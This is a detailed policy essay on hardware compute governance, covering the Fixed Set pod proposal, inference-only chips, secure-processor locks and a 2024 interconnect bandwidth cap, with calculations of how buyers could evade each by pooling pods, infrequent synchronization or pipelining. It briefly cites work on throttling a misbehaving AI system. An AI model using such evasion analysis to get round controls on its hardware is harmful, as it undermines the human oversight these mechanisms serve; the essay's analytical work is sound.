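In the same document that abolished the link test, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful AI models. Products with such a safeguard could then be exempt from the licence requirements for advanced chips (listed as 3A090) and computers containing them (4A090). The bureau's example was a product of up to 256 AI chips with fast links between them and at most 1 GB/s to anything outside.

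There was a commercial reason to want an exemption. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that export controls have to be far-reaching to work and that this harms American companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that hardware safeguards could let users in countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies keep using AI chips.

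In January 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, answered the bureau's question with a report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. They made two main proposals. Offline licensing would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. The Fixed Set, as Ansari summarises it, would let a chip communicate at high bandwidth only with a selected number of preauthorised chips in its pod, and would restrict its bandwidth to everything else.

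Someone must first decide which chips belong together. The bureau's example does not specify who, but the manufacturer is the obvious candidate, since Nvidia already fuses cryptographic keys into the H100 when it makes the chip. The manufacturer could record the members of each pod before shipping. The government would then decide whether the finished product qualified for the exemption.

The chips would then have to identify one another. In the bureau's version, each device holds a private key and gives the other devices a cryptographic signature. Typically, one chip sends a random number and the other signs it with its private key. The first chip then checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signature is valid and the key belongs to a member of the pod, the fast link opens. A chip from another pod would fail the check, so a buyer with two pods could not combine them into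 one pod twice the size.

Traffic to anything outside the pod would be limited to 1 GB/s "in at least one of the input or output direction". Limiting one direction is enough to obstruct ordinary data parallelism, which needs both. It obstructs one-way transfers less, such as sending a KV cache from a prefill pod to a decode pod.

### How a buyer might defeat it

The bureau asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent. In its own example, each device would keep its private key in a tamperproof part of the silicon, because a buyer who extracted the key could make an outside chip pass for a member of the pod. The product would also include the ordinary processors and network cards. Otherwise, a buyer could move the data out through one of those components without tampering with the AI chips.

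The buyer might also attack the mechanism that enforces the limit. Kulp and colleagues observed that the H100 already has counters that record how much data passes over NVLink and over its connection to the rest of the computer. With additional logic, a licence could set maximum values for them. Ansari considers such counters the weakest basis for governance against an adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. The H100 checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can report its state to an outside party. But these features protect cloud customers from one another, and Ansari sees a substantial gap between that protection and security against a government with the chips in its own buildings. That case matters most for an export exemption, because the buyer has the hardware and all the time it needs.

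Other attacks don't involve tampering with the hardware. A buyer could accept the 1 GB/s limit and try to train across many pods anyway. DeepSeek's figures show roughly how hard that would be. Suppose the company had divided its 2,048 chips into eight pods of 256.

If each pod held one copy of the model, every pod would have to send out its gradient at each step. For 671 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the gradient is 1.34 TB, which takes 22 minutes to send at 1 GB/s. DeepSeek's batches grew to about 63 million tokens, and a step of that size took about 20 seconds at the run's average speed. The run would need about 235,000 such steps, so communication alone would take about ten years.

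A pipeline across the pods does somewhat better. Each pod would hold an eighth of the layers and pass on one vector of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB, for each token. A 1 GB/s link carries 70,000 of these vectors per second, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 6.7 years.

The cap works very well against these two methods, slowing training by a factor of at least 45. It is much less effective if the copies don't have to synchronize at every step. If they exchanged updates once every hundred steps, the pods would calculate for 33 minutes and then need 22 minutes to communicate, and they could do much of that communication while calculating.

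### How large would a pod have to be?

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to block the training of large models "while allowing AI training capabilities at a small or medium scale". It did not mention inference when it described the exemption, so the assumption that inference needs little bandwidth cannot be attributed to the officials who devised the 1 GB/s figure. The assumption matters to the argument that customers could buy Fixed Set chips and still run the models they want.

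That argument doesn't depend on the internal claim, because links inside the pod stay fast. It depends only on the external claim and a mild version of the size claim, that one copy of the model fits inside the pod. At 2 bytes per token, the 1 GB/s cap allows 500 million tokens per second. If each of 256 chips produced 10,000 tokens per second, their output would use only about 5 MB/s, or half a percent of the cap. Loading a new model is slower, at 11 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 with one byte per weight, but an operator does that only occasionally. The cap would become a bottleneck if KV caches had to leave the pod. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the cache for a 4,096-token prompt is 1.34 GB, so the whole pod could send the caches for fewer than one prompt per second.

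Unlike the 2022 export rule, the Fixed Set sets a group size. Choosing that size involves a trade-off, because any pod large enough to serve a big model can also train one, given enough time. The table below shows this trade-off for pods of 80 GB H800s, assuming that every chip would work as efficiently as it did in DeepSeek's cluster.

| Chips in the pod | Total memory | Can it hold DeepSeek-V3 (671 GB)? | Time to train V3 inside the pod |
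|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 640 GB | No | does not fit |
| 64 | 5.1 TB | Yes | 4.8 years |
| 256 | 20.5 TB | Yes | 14 months |

A pod of eight would serve a 70-billion-parameter model comfortably, but V3 would have to be split across two pods or compressed further. A pipeline could split it within the cap, since 70,000 tokens per second can cross the boundary, though each token would take longer to produce. Pope and colleagues served PaLM on 64 chips with much less memory than these. By the standards of 2022 and 2023, 64 chips were therefore enough to serve the largest models quickly, and the bureau allowed far more than that, at 256. Some operators have since spread large sparse models over that many chips or more.

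The last column is less reassuring, because a buyer with a single pod of 256 H800s could have trained V3 in 14 months without sending anything outside the pod. The same number of Rubin chips, which are about four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, might take less than four months. One rack of 72 Rubin chips has as much memory as the 256 H800s. A limit set as a number of chips therefore loosens with every generation. Officials would have to keep lowering it to hold training back, while leaving enough room for growing models.

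### An idea that nobody has built

Interest in the Fixed Set continued after the bureau's request for comments. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets and restricting their bandwidth as possible export conditions to prevent unauthorised training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues (2025) name interconnect speed among the thresholds that an international body might use to define controlled chips, two years after the United States stopped using that threshold. But they doubt that limits on networking will be useful for long, because distributed training methods are improving so quickly.

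Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026, calls restrictions on chip-to-chip networking "technically contentious" and rates those built into chips as speculative, the lowest of four grades. Nvidia's NVLink already provides the fast connections within a group of chips that the Fixed Set requires, but nobody has built the governance restriction that would slow traffic to chips outside the authorised group. Ansari gives limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip a higher grade, near-term, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

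The delay could be long even if a manufacturer started now. For on-chip metering, which would also require new security hardware, Ansari cites the CNAS report's estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Chips already sold would stay unrestricted, as the H800s that DeepSeek used stayed in China after the bureau tightened the rule that had allowed their export.

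One of Ansari's two main objections is that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, progress that also worries Ramiah and colleagues. These runs synchronize infrequently, which would weaken a 1 GB/s cap, so the cap's value depends on how well such methods work for the largest models.

The other objection is that nobody has published a quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Work from 2024 on pods with limits built into the network equipment partly addresses this question for AI, but not for scientific computing. A climate model split across thousands of chips also exchanges large amounts of data at every step, so a Fixed Set would block it as well as frontier training.

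## Could a chip be built that runs models but cannot train them?

The Fixed Set would slow the links around a group of ordinary AI chips. An inference-only chip would have the restriction built in, so it could run finished models but could not practically be used to train large ones. Inspectors could then clear a data center by confirming which chips it contained, without monitoring what the chips were doing. This would rarely work with today's chips because most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report.

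Designers could leave out operations that training needs, limit the chip's arithmetic, memory or precision, slow its links to other chips, or add a secure processor that permits only approved work. Only slowing the links depends directly on the assumption that inference needs little bandwidth between chips.

### Leaving out the backward pass

Scher and Thiergart's hopes for inference-only chips rest mainly on leaving out operations that training needs. They note that some existing inference chips calculate in a fixed order suited to the forward pass and lack the corresponding operations for the backward pass. Their examples of chips made for inference are Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu. But manufacturers are trying to make such chips good at inference rather than bad at training, and Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 blog post whose author trained a model on Inferentia.

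The two kinds of work are hard to separate because they use nearly the same arithmetic. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W:

y = Wx.

Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to y. The backward pass then computes

Wᵀg, which goes to the previous layer, and gxᵀ, the correction to W,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. For a batch of tokens, both are matrix multiplications, which every inference chip does quickly. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as the forward pass alone, but most of it is the same kind. An inference chip is more likely to lack the support around the multiplications, such as a way to keep activations until the backward pass needs them or to write corrected weights back to memory.

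Scher and Thiergart think a highly competent adversary could probably get around such gaps, for example by moving the missing steps to other chips or by approximating them. The chips would also have to block future training methods, including any that researchers might develop specifically for them. They therefore warn that the task may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". They also count inference-only chips among the mechanisms most closely tied to today's language models, so a different kind of AI might make the restriction useless.

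The report estimates that developing and testing such a chip would take at least two years and probably longer. Manufacturers would then need more time for mass production, because the chips can play a key role only if they make up a substantial part of all computing power. For this reason, the report lists them among the mechanisms that need early work. A separate table gives a slightly more optimistic assessment, with "medium" feasibility and a range of one to four years.

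### Slowing the arithmetic: the H20

A designer could make training slow rather than impossible. Nvidia's H20, designed for China after the 2023 export rule, provides a rough test of this approach. The memory figures below come from Somala's *Ban the H20*, and the others come from Nvidia's specifications.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 989 | 148 |
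| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, yet Somala reports that its peak rate of generating tokens is 20% higher. With small batches, it also takes 25% less time between tokens. Chips typically use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training, so most of the capacity the H20 lacks would have been idle during token generation.

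Training needs a lot of arithmetic, so it takes many more H20s than H800s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 54 days, and doing the same at that efficiency would take about 13,700 H20s. A company that can buy enough H20s can still train on them. In 2025 the Washington think tank IFP reported that three Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, which together have as much arithmetic capacity as about 195,000 H100s. China already had roughly a million H20s. IFP also found evidence that one of the buyers, Tencent, may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s.

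Fast links made H20s easier to combine in this way. Nvidia's decision to keep those links is only weak evidence that inference needs them, because the 2023 export rule no longer counted link speed and so gave Nvidia no reason to reduce it. IFP, which wanted to restrict China's inference as well as its training, proposed adding memory bandwidth as an export criterion.

Limits on memory and precision look less promising. Training takes about 10 bytes per parameter and serving takes one or two, so a chip with 288 GB could hold a model of up to 288 billion parameters for serving but only about 29 billion for training. But linked chips can pool their memory, and serving many users also takes a lot of memory for KV caches. Limiting chips to low precision is no longer a reliable barrier either, because DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Scher and Thiergart mention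 precision only as one of several signs that might help inspectors tell training from inference, and they think a developer could easily fake many of them.

A designer might also weaken a part of the chip that one kind of work uses more heavily. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated changes to an Nvidia A100's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. Cutting the level-2 cache to an eighth of its size slowed prefill by as much as 80% and had a negligible effect on decode. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed decode by 80% and left prefill almost unchanged.

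Ma and Forzani wanted a way to slow down a misbehaving AI system, and tested only inference. Their result may still apply to training, because training's forward pass resembles prefill. Chips with little cache might therefore be poor at training but good at decode, and operators would then need other chips for prefill. But the decode tests used small batches, and the contrast may be weaker for the large batches that commercial services run.

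### What slow links would do to serving

A chip with slow links to every other chip would depend most heavily on the assumption that inference needs little bandwidth between chips. Nobody sells such a chip as a safeguard. Ansari quotes an assessment that chips designed with networking limits "do not exist today", although manufacturers might be able to develop them.

Such a chip could still be useful, because a single chip can now serve a fairly large model. With the 70-billion-parameter example loaded at 2 bytes per weight, a Rubin chip has 148 GB left for KV caches, enough for 64 users with about 7,000 tokens each. Reading the full 288 GB of memory takes 15 milliseconds, so each user could receive up to 67 tokens per second without any traffic between chips.

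An operator who wants faster answers would divide the model among several chips with tensor parallelism. Eight chips could read the same 288 GB in 1.9 milliseconds, but they would have to exchange about 2.6 MB for each new token, which comes to 168 MB when all 64 users get one. The next table adds the time for this exchange to the reading time. It leaves out the fixed delay of each message and the extra traffic from attention, so the real speeds would be lower.

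| Arrangement | Link speed per chip, one direction | Time for the exchange | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | none needed | none | 67 | 4,300 |
| Eight chips | more than 1 TB/s (Rubin's NVLink) | 0.1 ms | 500 | 4,000 |
| Eight chips | 32 GB/s (RTX 4090) | 5 ms | 140 | 1,100 |
| Eight chips | 1 GB/s | 168 ms | 6 | 47 |

With fast links between chips, users get answers more than seven times as quickly as they would from one chip, and each chip produces almost as much as it would alone. With a gaming card's links, answers come twice as quickly as from one chip, but each chip produces only about a quarter as much as it would alone. At 1 GB/s, adding chips makes the service far slower than using one. Manufacturers of inference chips therefore have a commercial reason to add bandwidth, since it lets their customers sell faster answers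 at little extra cost per token.

Inference can also need high bandwidth between chips when a model is too large for one chip. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB at one byte per weight, so it needs at least three Rubin chips. These exchange data at every sparse layer unless the operator runs them as a pipeline, which gives slower answers.

Commercial products mostly follow this logic. Google introduced its Ironwood TPU in 2025 as a chip for the age of inference. Each chip has 1.2 TB/s of links, counting both directions, and a pod can contain 9,216 chips. Groq's first chip has only 230 MB of memory, all of it on-chip and extremely fast, so Groq spread the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 over 576 chips. A designer who limits memory to obstruct training would likewise force operators to spread each model copy over more chips, which would need good links.

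One exception is the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that Nvidia announced in 2025 and designed without NVLink. A chip with weaker links can therefore make commercial sense for one stage of serving, but decode still runs on chips with fast links.

### A processor that permits only approved work

Ordinary AI chips could also carry a lock that restricts some functions until someone authorises them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could use such restrictions to enforce a training mode or an inference mode. The most detailed work on such locks concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. In this design, a tamper-proof enclosure contains the AI chip and a secure processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block any data passing between the chip and the outside. If someone opens the enclosure, the system can erase its secret keys and destroy the chip.

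Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, proposed that these chips should by default communicate with each other only at very low bandwidth. They expected this to make the chips hard to use for any work too large for a single chip. An owner could ask the secure processors to form a small cluster, much like a Fixed Set, as long as its total computing power stayed below a threshold. The limit on traffic leaving the cluster might apply to the average over several days, so that owners could load data quickly at the start of a job.

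The secure processor might lift these limits for work that a regulator had signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe. Petrie and colleagues did not assume that slow links would leave inference unharmed, since their design could give approved inference faster links than other work.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) repeats an earlier claim that the experts in a sparse model exchange no significant amount of data. This is wrong for models like DeepSeek-V3, whose tokens travel between experts on different chips.

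The 2025 report also develops the idea of signed work. A chip whose licence had expired could still perform a small set of permanently allowed activities, which could include running particular models with particular safeguards. If authorities signed the most popular models, most inference chips could operate without a licence, and owners would apply for one only if they wanted to develop models. Such a chip would be close to inference-only, but its owner could unlock it with permission. However, a permanent approval is hard to withdraw if people later find a dangerous use for the model.

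The secure processor must also recognise approved work. Scher and Thiergart describe an "allow list", in which an international authority would issue the exact code for a task such as running Llama 70B on a particular type of server, and the chips would refuse any other code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses a software framework that does not offer the forbidden operations. Another option in the paper is for the developer to declare every calculation in advance, so that the processor can compare the declaration with what the chip does.

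Declaring everything in advance works for a fixed number of inference steps with a dense model. It does not work in the usual form for a sparse model, because each token's route is determined only as the model runs. The developer would have to declare each operation as it happened, and the secure processor could recalculate a random sample to check the results.

Heavy traffic inside a model copy also makes the secure processor harder to build. If the processor sat on an H100's NVLink connections, it would have to handle up to 900 GB/s, compared with 128 GB/s on the chip's route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the NVLink traffic would take roughly 3% of the H100's computing power. They think modifying or replacing the network card is a promising alternative, since outside companies might be able to do this without the chip manufacturer's help.

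Authorities could update the rules as training methods changed, which is a great advantage over a chip with missing operations. But the rules work only if the enclosure resists tampering, and Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build the safeguards into new chips and for those chips to replace older ones in frontier development. Adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips or servers could be faster, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to three years.

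### Whom would it stop?

Inference-only chips might still restrain companies even if states could work around them. Scher and Thiergart think imperfect versions could be very useful for domestic regulation, because companies are generally less capable than states and more likely to obey the law. A company that secretly adapted thousands of these chips for training would also have to trust its employees not to report it. An ordinary customer that served only models that fit on one chip would lose little by buying chips with slow links.

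Even a perfect inference-only chip could still help develop new models. IFP points out that companies use inference to generate synthetic training data and to produce the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning. A developer could do this work on inference-only chips and reserve its unrestricted chips for the gradient calculations. The restriction would still limit how many chips could calculate gradients, but it would not cover a growing share of the computing that goes into a new model.

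The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips could only run models. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. The memory threshold is particularly strict for chips like the H20. Fourteen H20s would exceed it, but it would take 107 to exceed the threshold for computing power.

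Governments that could not wait for new chips might restrict existing ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that newly trained weights disappear before a developer can finish uploading them to inference servers. An inference service could reload its unchanged model after each wipe, but it would have to recompute its KV caches. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that worked under such constraints, unless AI greatly accelerated the research.

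## How was a bandwidth cap for pods calculated in 2024?

Governments could also restrict existing chips by changing the network around them. Scher and Thiergart develop this idea of an interconnect limit in an appendix to their November 2024 report. They started from the Fixed Set but restricted the cables and switches instead of the chips. An operator would sort the chips it already owns into pods of about 128. Links inside a pod would stay fast, but the link from the pod to everything else would carry only about 1 Mb/s, less than most home internet connections.

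The outside link would pass through a device with a physical switch that sets its speed to either 1 Mb/s or a standard 400 Gb/s. A camera or a visiting inspector could see which setting was in use. Operators need the fast setting to load a model, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing it briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would visit at random times and monitor the supply of approved cables, in case someone had altered them to run faster. Each pod might also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone would carry 500 times as much data as the permitted link.

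Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years, because existing equipment would need only small changes. But a country leaving the agreement could restore the fast links just as easily.

### Where the boundary goes

Scher and Thiergart estimated that around ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but they chose pods of 128 because tensor parallelism across more chips makes serving much more efficient. Their cap therefore requires only that one copy of a model fit on 128 chips, rather than on a few, and it does not depend on the chips within a pod needing little bandwidth between them.

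One suggested use for the cap works only if the internal claim is false. A data center wired in pods of four chips could show that it was not serving very large models, because such a model would have to run across the slow links between pods. The main proposal depends on the external claim, that only text goes in and out of each copy of the model.

Scher and Thiergart's example is Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. According to Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model at 2 bytes per weight does not fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s. Meta therefore ran it on 16 chips in two servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between the two.

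Those 16 chips read prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second. For each token, the first server had to send the second a vector of 16,384 numbers, or 32,768 bytes, which adds up to 164 MB/s. A 1 Mb/s link between the servers would have carried fewer than four tokens per second. The cap does not affect this traffic if both servers are in one pod.

### What ordinary training needs

Scher and Thiergart describe their calculation as illustrative. They tried to choose assumptions that would lower the bandwidth estimate for training and raise the one for inference, to see whether a gap would remain.

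For much of the training run, Meta used 16,384 H100s in 128 data-parallel groups. Each group had 128 chips and held one copy of the model, and Scher and Thiergart took this as their pod size. (Meta itself uses "pod" for a group of 3,072 chips.) In each step, gradients of 2 bytes per parameter pass into and out of the pod, so the volume in each direction is

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB.

Scher and Thiergart give the figure as 812 GB, but the difference is too small to matter. Meta actually sent gradients at 4 bytes per value, so the outgoing volume was twice the calculated figure.

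The length of a step follows from the amount of arithmetic. A batch contained about 16.8 million tokens, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations per second:

(6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million) / (16,384 × 400 trillion) = 6.2 seconds.

Each pod therefore needs

812 GB / 6.2 seconds = 131 GB/s in each direction.

Each chip had a 400 Gb/s link, so the 128 chips of a pod could together send 6,400 GB/s, about 50 times the average needed to send the gradients. A cap at a tenth of normal data-center speed might therefore not slow training at all.

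### What serving needs

For inference, Scher and Thiergart scaled Meta's 5,000 tokens per second from 16 chips to 128. At 17 bits per token, that gives

5,000 / 16 × 128 × 17 bits = 680,000 bits per second, or 85 KB/s.

This is the incoming traffic of a pod that only processes prompts. Generating answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so a full pod would send out 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart used the larger figure to be cautious.

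They also checked it against the training run, where Meta had used groups of the right size. Each group processed 131,072 tokens per step. The identifiers for those tokens take up 278 KB, so the text alone required 45 KB/s, the same order of magnitude as the estimate for inference.

Dividing 131 GB/s by 85 KB/s gives a ratio of about 1.5 million. Even large errors in the inputs would leave a wide gap between ordinary training and serving.

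### An allowance for training that communicates less

A developer trying to evade the cap would train in a way that reduced the traffic between pods. Scher and Thiergart considered two methods of doing this and assumed that each could reduce the traffic a hundredfold.

The first way to reduce communication between pods is to synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends out the total change in its weights. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment on a model with 150 million parameters, in which exchanging updates every 500 steps gave results similar to ordinary training. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, exchanging updates every 125 steps gave slightly worse results than ordinary training.

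The second method is compression, in which a pod sends only the largest changes and uses fewer bits for each. One technique had reduced the volume by a factor of 117 without harming the results, but only in fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two reductions is imprecise and that this adjustment is a large source of error.

Together, the savings reduce the traffic to 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s in each direction. Scher and Thiergart wanted a cap that would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold while leaving enough bandwidth for text, and they suggested 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s).

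| Traffic of one pod | Rate in one direction | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 131 GB/s | 1 million times as high |
| Training with both savings | 13.1 MB/s | 105 times as high |
| Suggested cap | 125 KB/s | |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s | 68% |
| Writing answers | 17 KB/s | 14% |

Sending 8.12 GB at 125 KB/s takes 18 hours, while the computing between exchanges takes about ten minutes. The 54-day period of training described in Meta's report would take more than 15 years under the cap. With ordinary data parallelism, sending a single gradient would take 75 days.

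Loading the finished model would also take 75 days, because the weights take up as much space as the gradient. The switch therefore needs a fast setting, at which one 400 Gb/s link could load the model in 16 seconds. A cheating operator could use that time to average the weights of several pods, though in 48 hours a pod would complete nearly 28,000 steps, over 50 times as many as DiLoCo's 500, so the copies would probably drift too far apart for averaging to work well. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of these fast periods to future work, but they suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. A fast period that applied only to incoming data would let an operator load a model without letting newly trained weights out.

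A stricter cap would add little protection. One pod with no outside link could train at 1/128 of the speed of Meta's cluster. The cap slows 128 linked pods by a factor of 105, so together they train barely faster than one pod. To slow training much further, inspectors would have to require smaller pods, which would make serving less efficient. A single pod of 128 H100s, working as efficiently as Meta's cluster, would need about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit for a training run in the 2025 draft treaty.

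### How the allowance compares with later training runs

The allowance was generous for its time, and it still exceeds the savings in a large training run from 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146.

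That factor is correct only if the uncompressed gradient uses 4 bytes per value. With the 2 bytes per value that Scher and Thiergart assumed, the compression is about 73-fold. Together with the less frequent exchanges, this reduced the data each participant sent by a factor of about 2,200, less than the factor of 10,000 in the allowance.

The run would have exceeded the cap. Each participant sent about 2 GB in a round of roughly 21 minutes, an average of 1.6 MB/s or 12 times the cap, and also downloaded the others' updates. A pod of 128 chips would finish its steps sooner and so need even more bandwidth. But the method produced a useful model. Lidin and colleagues report that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text.

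*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, addresses the delays that come with infrequent exchanges. Each group of chips exchanges one part of the model at a time, in the background, and a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others. The researchers report results comparable to ordinary training for both dense and sparse models. This makes it more realistic to assume, as Scher and Thiergart did, that pods can communicate while they compute. But each group still has to exchange every part of the model eventually, so a hard bandwidth cap would slow training about as much as before.

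### Splitting one model across pods

Scher and Thiergart based the cap on data parallelism, then checked whether a developer could avoid it by using a pipeline, which would send only activations between pods. For Llama, a token's vector is about 15,000 times as large as its identifier, so the gap between training and serving is much smaller than a factor of 1.5 million.

Their example is a developer who claims to be serving models on 128 pods but is secretly training one very deep model across all of them. They made the model unusually narrow to help the cheater, with 5,000 numbers per vector. At 2 bytes each, the cap allows

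125,000 / (5,000 × 2) = 12.5 tokens per second.

Even if compression made the pods a hundred times faster, they would process only 1,250 tokens per second. Meta's cluster processed about 2.6 million per second, roughly 2,000 times as many.

This check covers only one long pipeline. A developer could combine pipelining with data parallelism by splitting each copy of the model between two pods and averaging the copies every hundred steps. For a model with as many parameters as Llama but the same narrow vectors, the cap would still slow training by a factor of about 85, even if everything that crosses the boundary were compressed a hundredfold. This is slightly better than data parallelism alone, but not by enough to get around the cap.

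Scher and Thiergart saw other ways pipelines might become a problem. The width of the largest models grows more slowly than their total size, so a bigger model needs only slightly more pipeline traffic. Future sparse models might also let developers compress activations much more. And if inspectors set the limit based on the workload an operator declared, the operator could claim to be serving requests in batches of 16,000 and use the bandwidth to train with a batch of one.

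Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which other researchers used pipeline parallelism to train 1-billion-parameter models efficiently over 500 Mb/s links. This suggests that a cap of 500 Mb/s would be too high. Scher and Thiergart concluded that an effective limit would probably have to be below hundreds of megabits per second.

### How much room the cap leaves for serving

The inference estimate is the weaker part of the calculation. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated it from 16 chips to 128, and they warn that throughput per chip probably changes with pod size. They found little public data on large inference clusters to check the estimate against.

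The suggested cap is only 47% above their estimate of 85 KB/s, so a modest improvement in serving could push traffic past it. Meta found that switching much of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers made prompt reading up to 50% faster. A 50% speedup would raise the estimate to about 128 KB/s, just over the cap. Compressing the tokens could reduce the bandwidth needed, although Scher and Thiergart's suggestion that a token might take less than one bit seems optimistic for ordinary text.

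Faster chips and sparse models have since increased the traffic much more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who built a prototype of the mechanism in 2026 under Scher's supervision, estimated that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 MB/s for tokens. This is 11 times the 2024 cap, which was for almost twice as many chips. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests 1 Gb/s for a pod of 72 chips, a thousand times the 2024 cap.

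Raising the cap to match would make it less effective against training. DeepSeek-R1 is the same size as V3, so its gradient is also 1.34 TB. With a step of ten seconds, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume, ordinary data parallelism would need 134 GB/s in each direction, almost the same as for Llama. Training would therefore need about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as serving, down from 1.5 million times. If a developer achieved the full 10,000-fold saving, a cap that just allowed 1.4 MB/s of text would slow training only about tenfold. This comparison assumes a high serving speed and no token compression, so the real gap may be larger. But an agreement could not simply keep the 2024 figure as models and chips changed.

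The calculation also assumes that only text crosses the pod's boundary, so images and video are a problem. All 128 chips share a 125 KB/s link, which takes eight seconds to send a 1 MB image out of the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting many pods to text and applying extra oversight to the others, or allowing models to receive images but not produce them. They acknowledge that blocking image and video services would be costly.

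The cap, like inference-only chips, would do little to restrict the inference that produces synthetic training data. Scher and Thiergart recognise that if generating this data came to take up most of the computing in training, interconnect limits might no longer slow training much.

### Keeping each request inside one pod

The estimate of 85 KB/s also depends on every stage of serving a request taking place inside one pod, a condition that Scher and Thiergart do not state. Otherwise, the outside link would carry more than the prompt and the answer. Meta's setup met this condition because all the layers of its dense model were on the same 16 chips.

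An operator could break the condition without training anything. It might place some of a sparse model's experts in a second pod, or keep KV caches in storage that several pods share. If it ran prefill and decode in different pods, the KV cache would have to cross the slow link between them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache is about 516 KB per prompt token, so at 125 KB/s, sending the cache for one token would take about four seconds.

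## Does a served model still run on a few weakly linked chips?

The 128-chip pod of 2024 kept its internal links fast, so Scher and Thiergart did not have to work out how little bandwidth a served model needs. Stricter rules would either connect only a few chips, which relies on the size claim, or slow every link, which relies on the internal claim. An operator could still run the largest models of 2025 and 2026 in the way both claims describe if it had to, but companies serving millions of customers do not. A model with a trillion parameters fits on four to eight chips, but operators often spread one copy over dozens of chips or more, and producing a single token can then move about 10 MB between them.

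### Why operators spread sparse models so widely

Large batches make tokens cheaper because each reading of the weights serves every user in the batch. With a dense model, 256 users in decode supply 256 tokens for every block of weights. With a sparse model, most of those tokens go to other experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in each sparse layer and sends each token to eight of them, so an average expert receives 1/32 of the tokens. Giving every expert 256 tokens takes a batch of

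256 × 32 = 8,192 tokens,

which in decode means 8,192 users at once. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the usual load in decode at no more than 256 tokens per expert, and even then the chips spend more time reading weights than calculating. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, the company's description of its own service in February 2025, gives the model's sparsity as the reason it needs such large batches.

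One server cannot hold the KV caches of 8,192 users. When DeepSeek's service produced a token, the cache held 4,989 earlier tokens on average. At 70 KB per token, that is 350 MB per user, or 2.9 TB for all 8,192. Together with the model's 671 GB of weights, the caches would fill 45 H800s.

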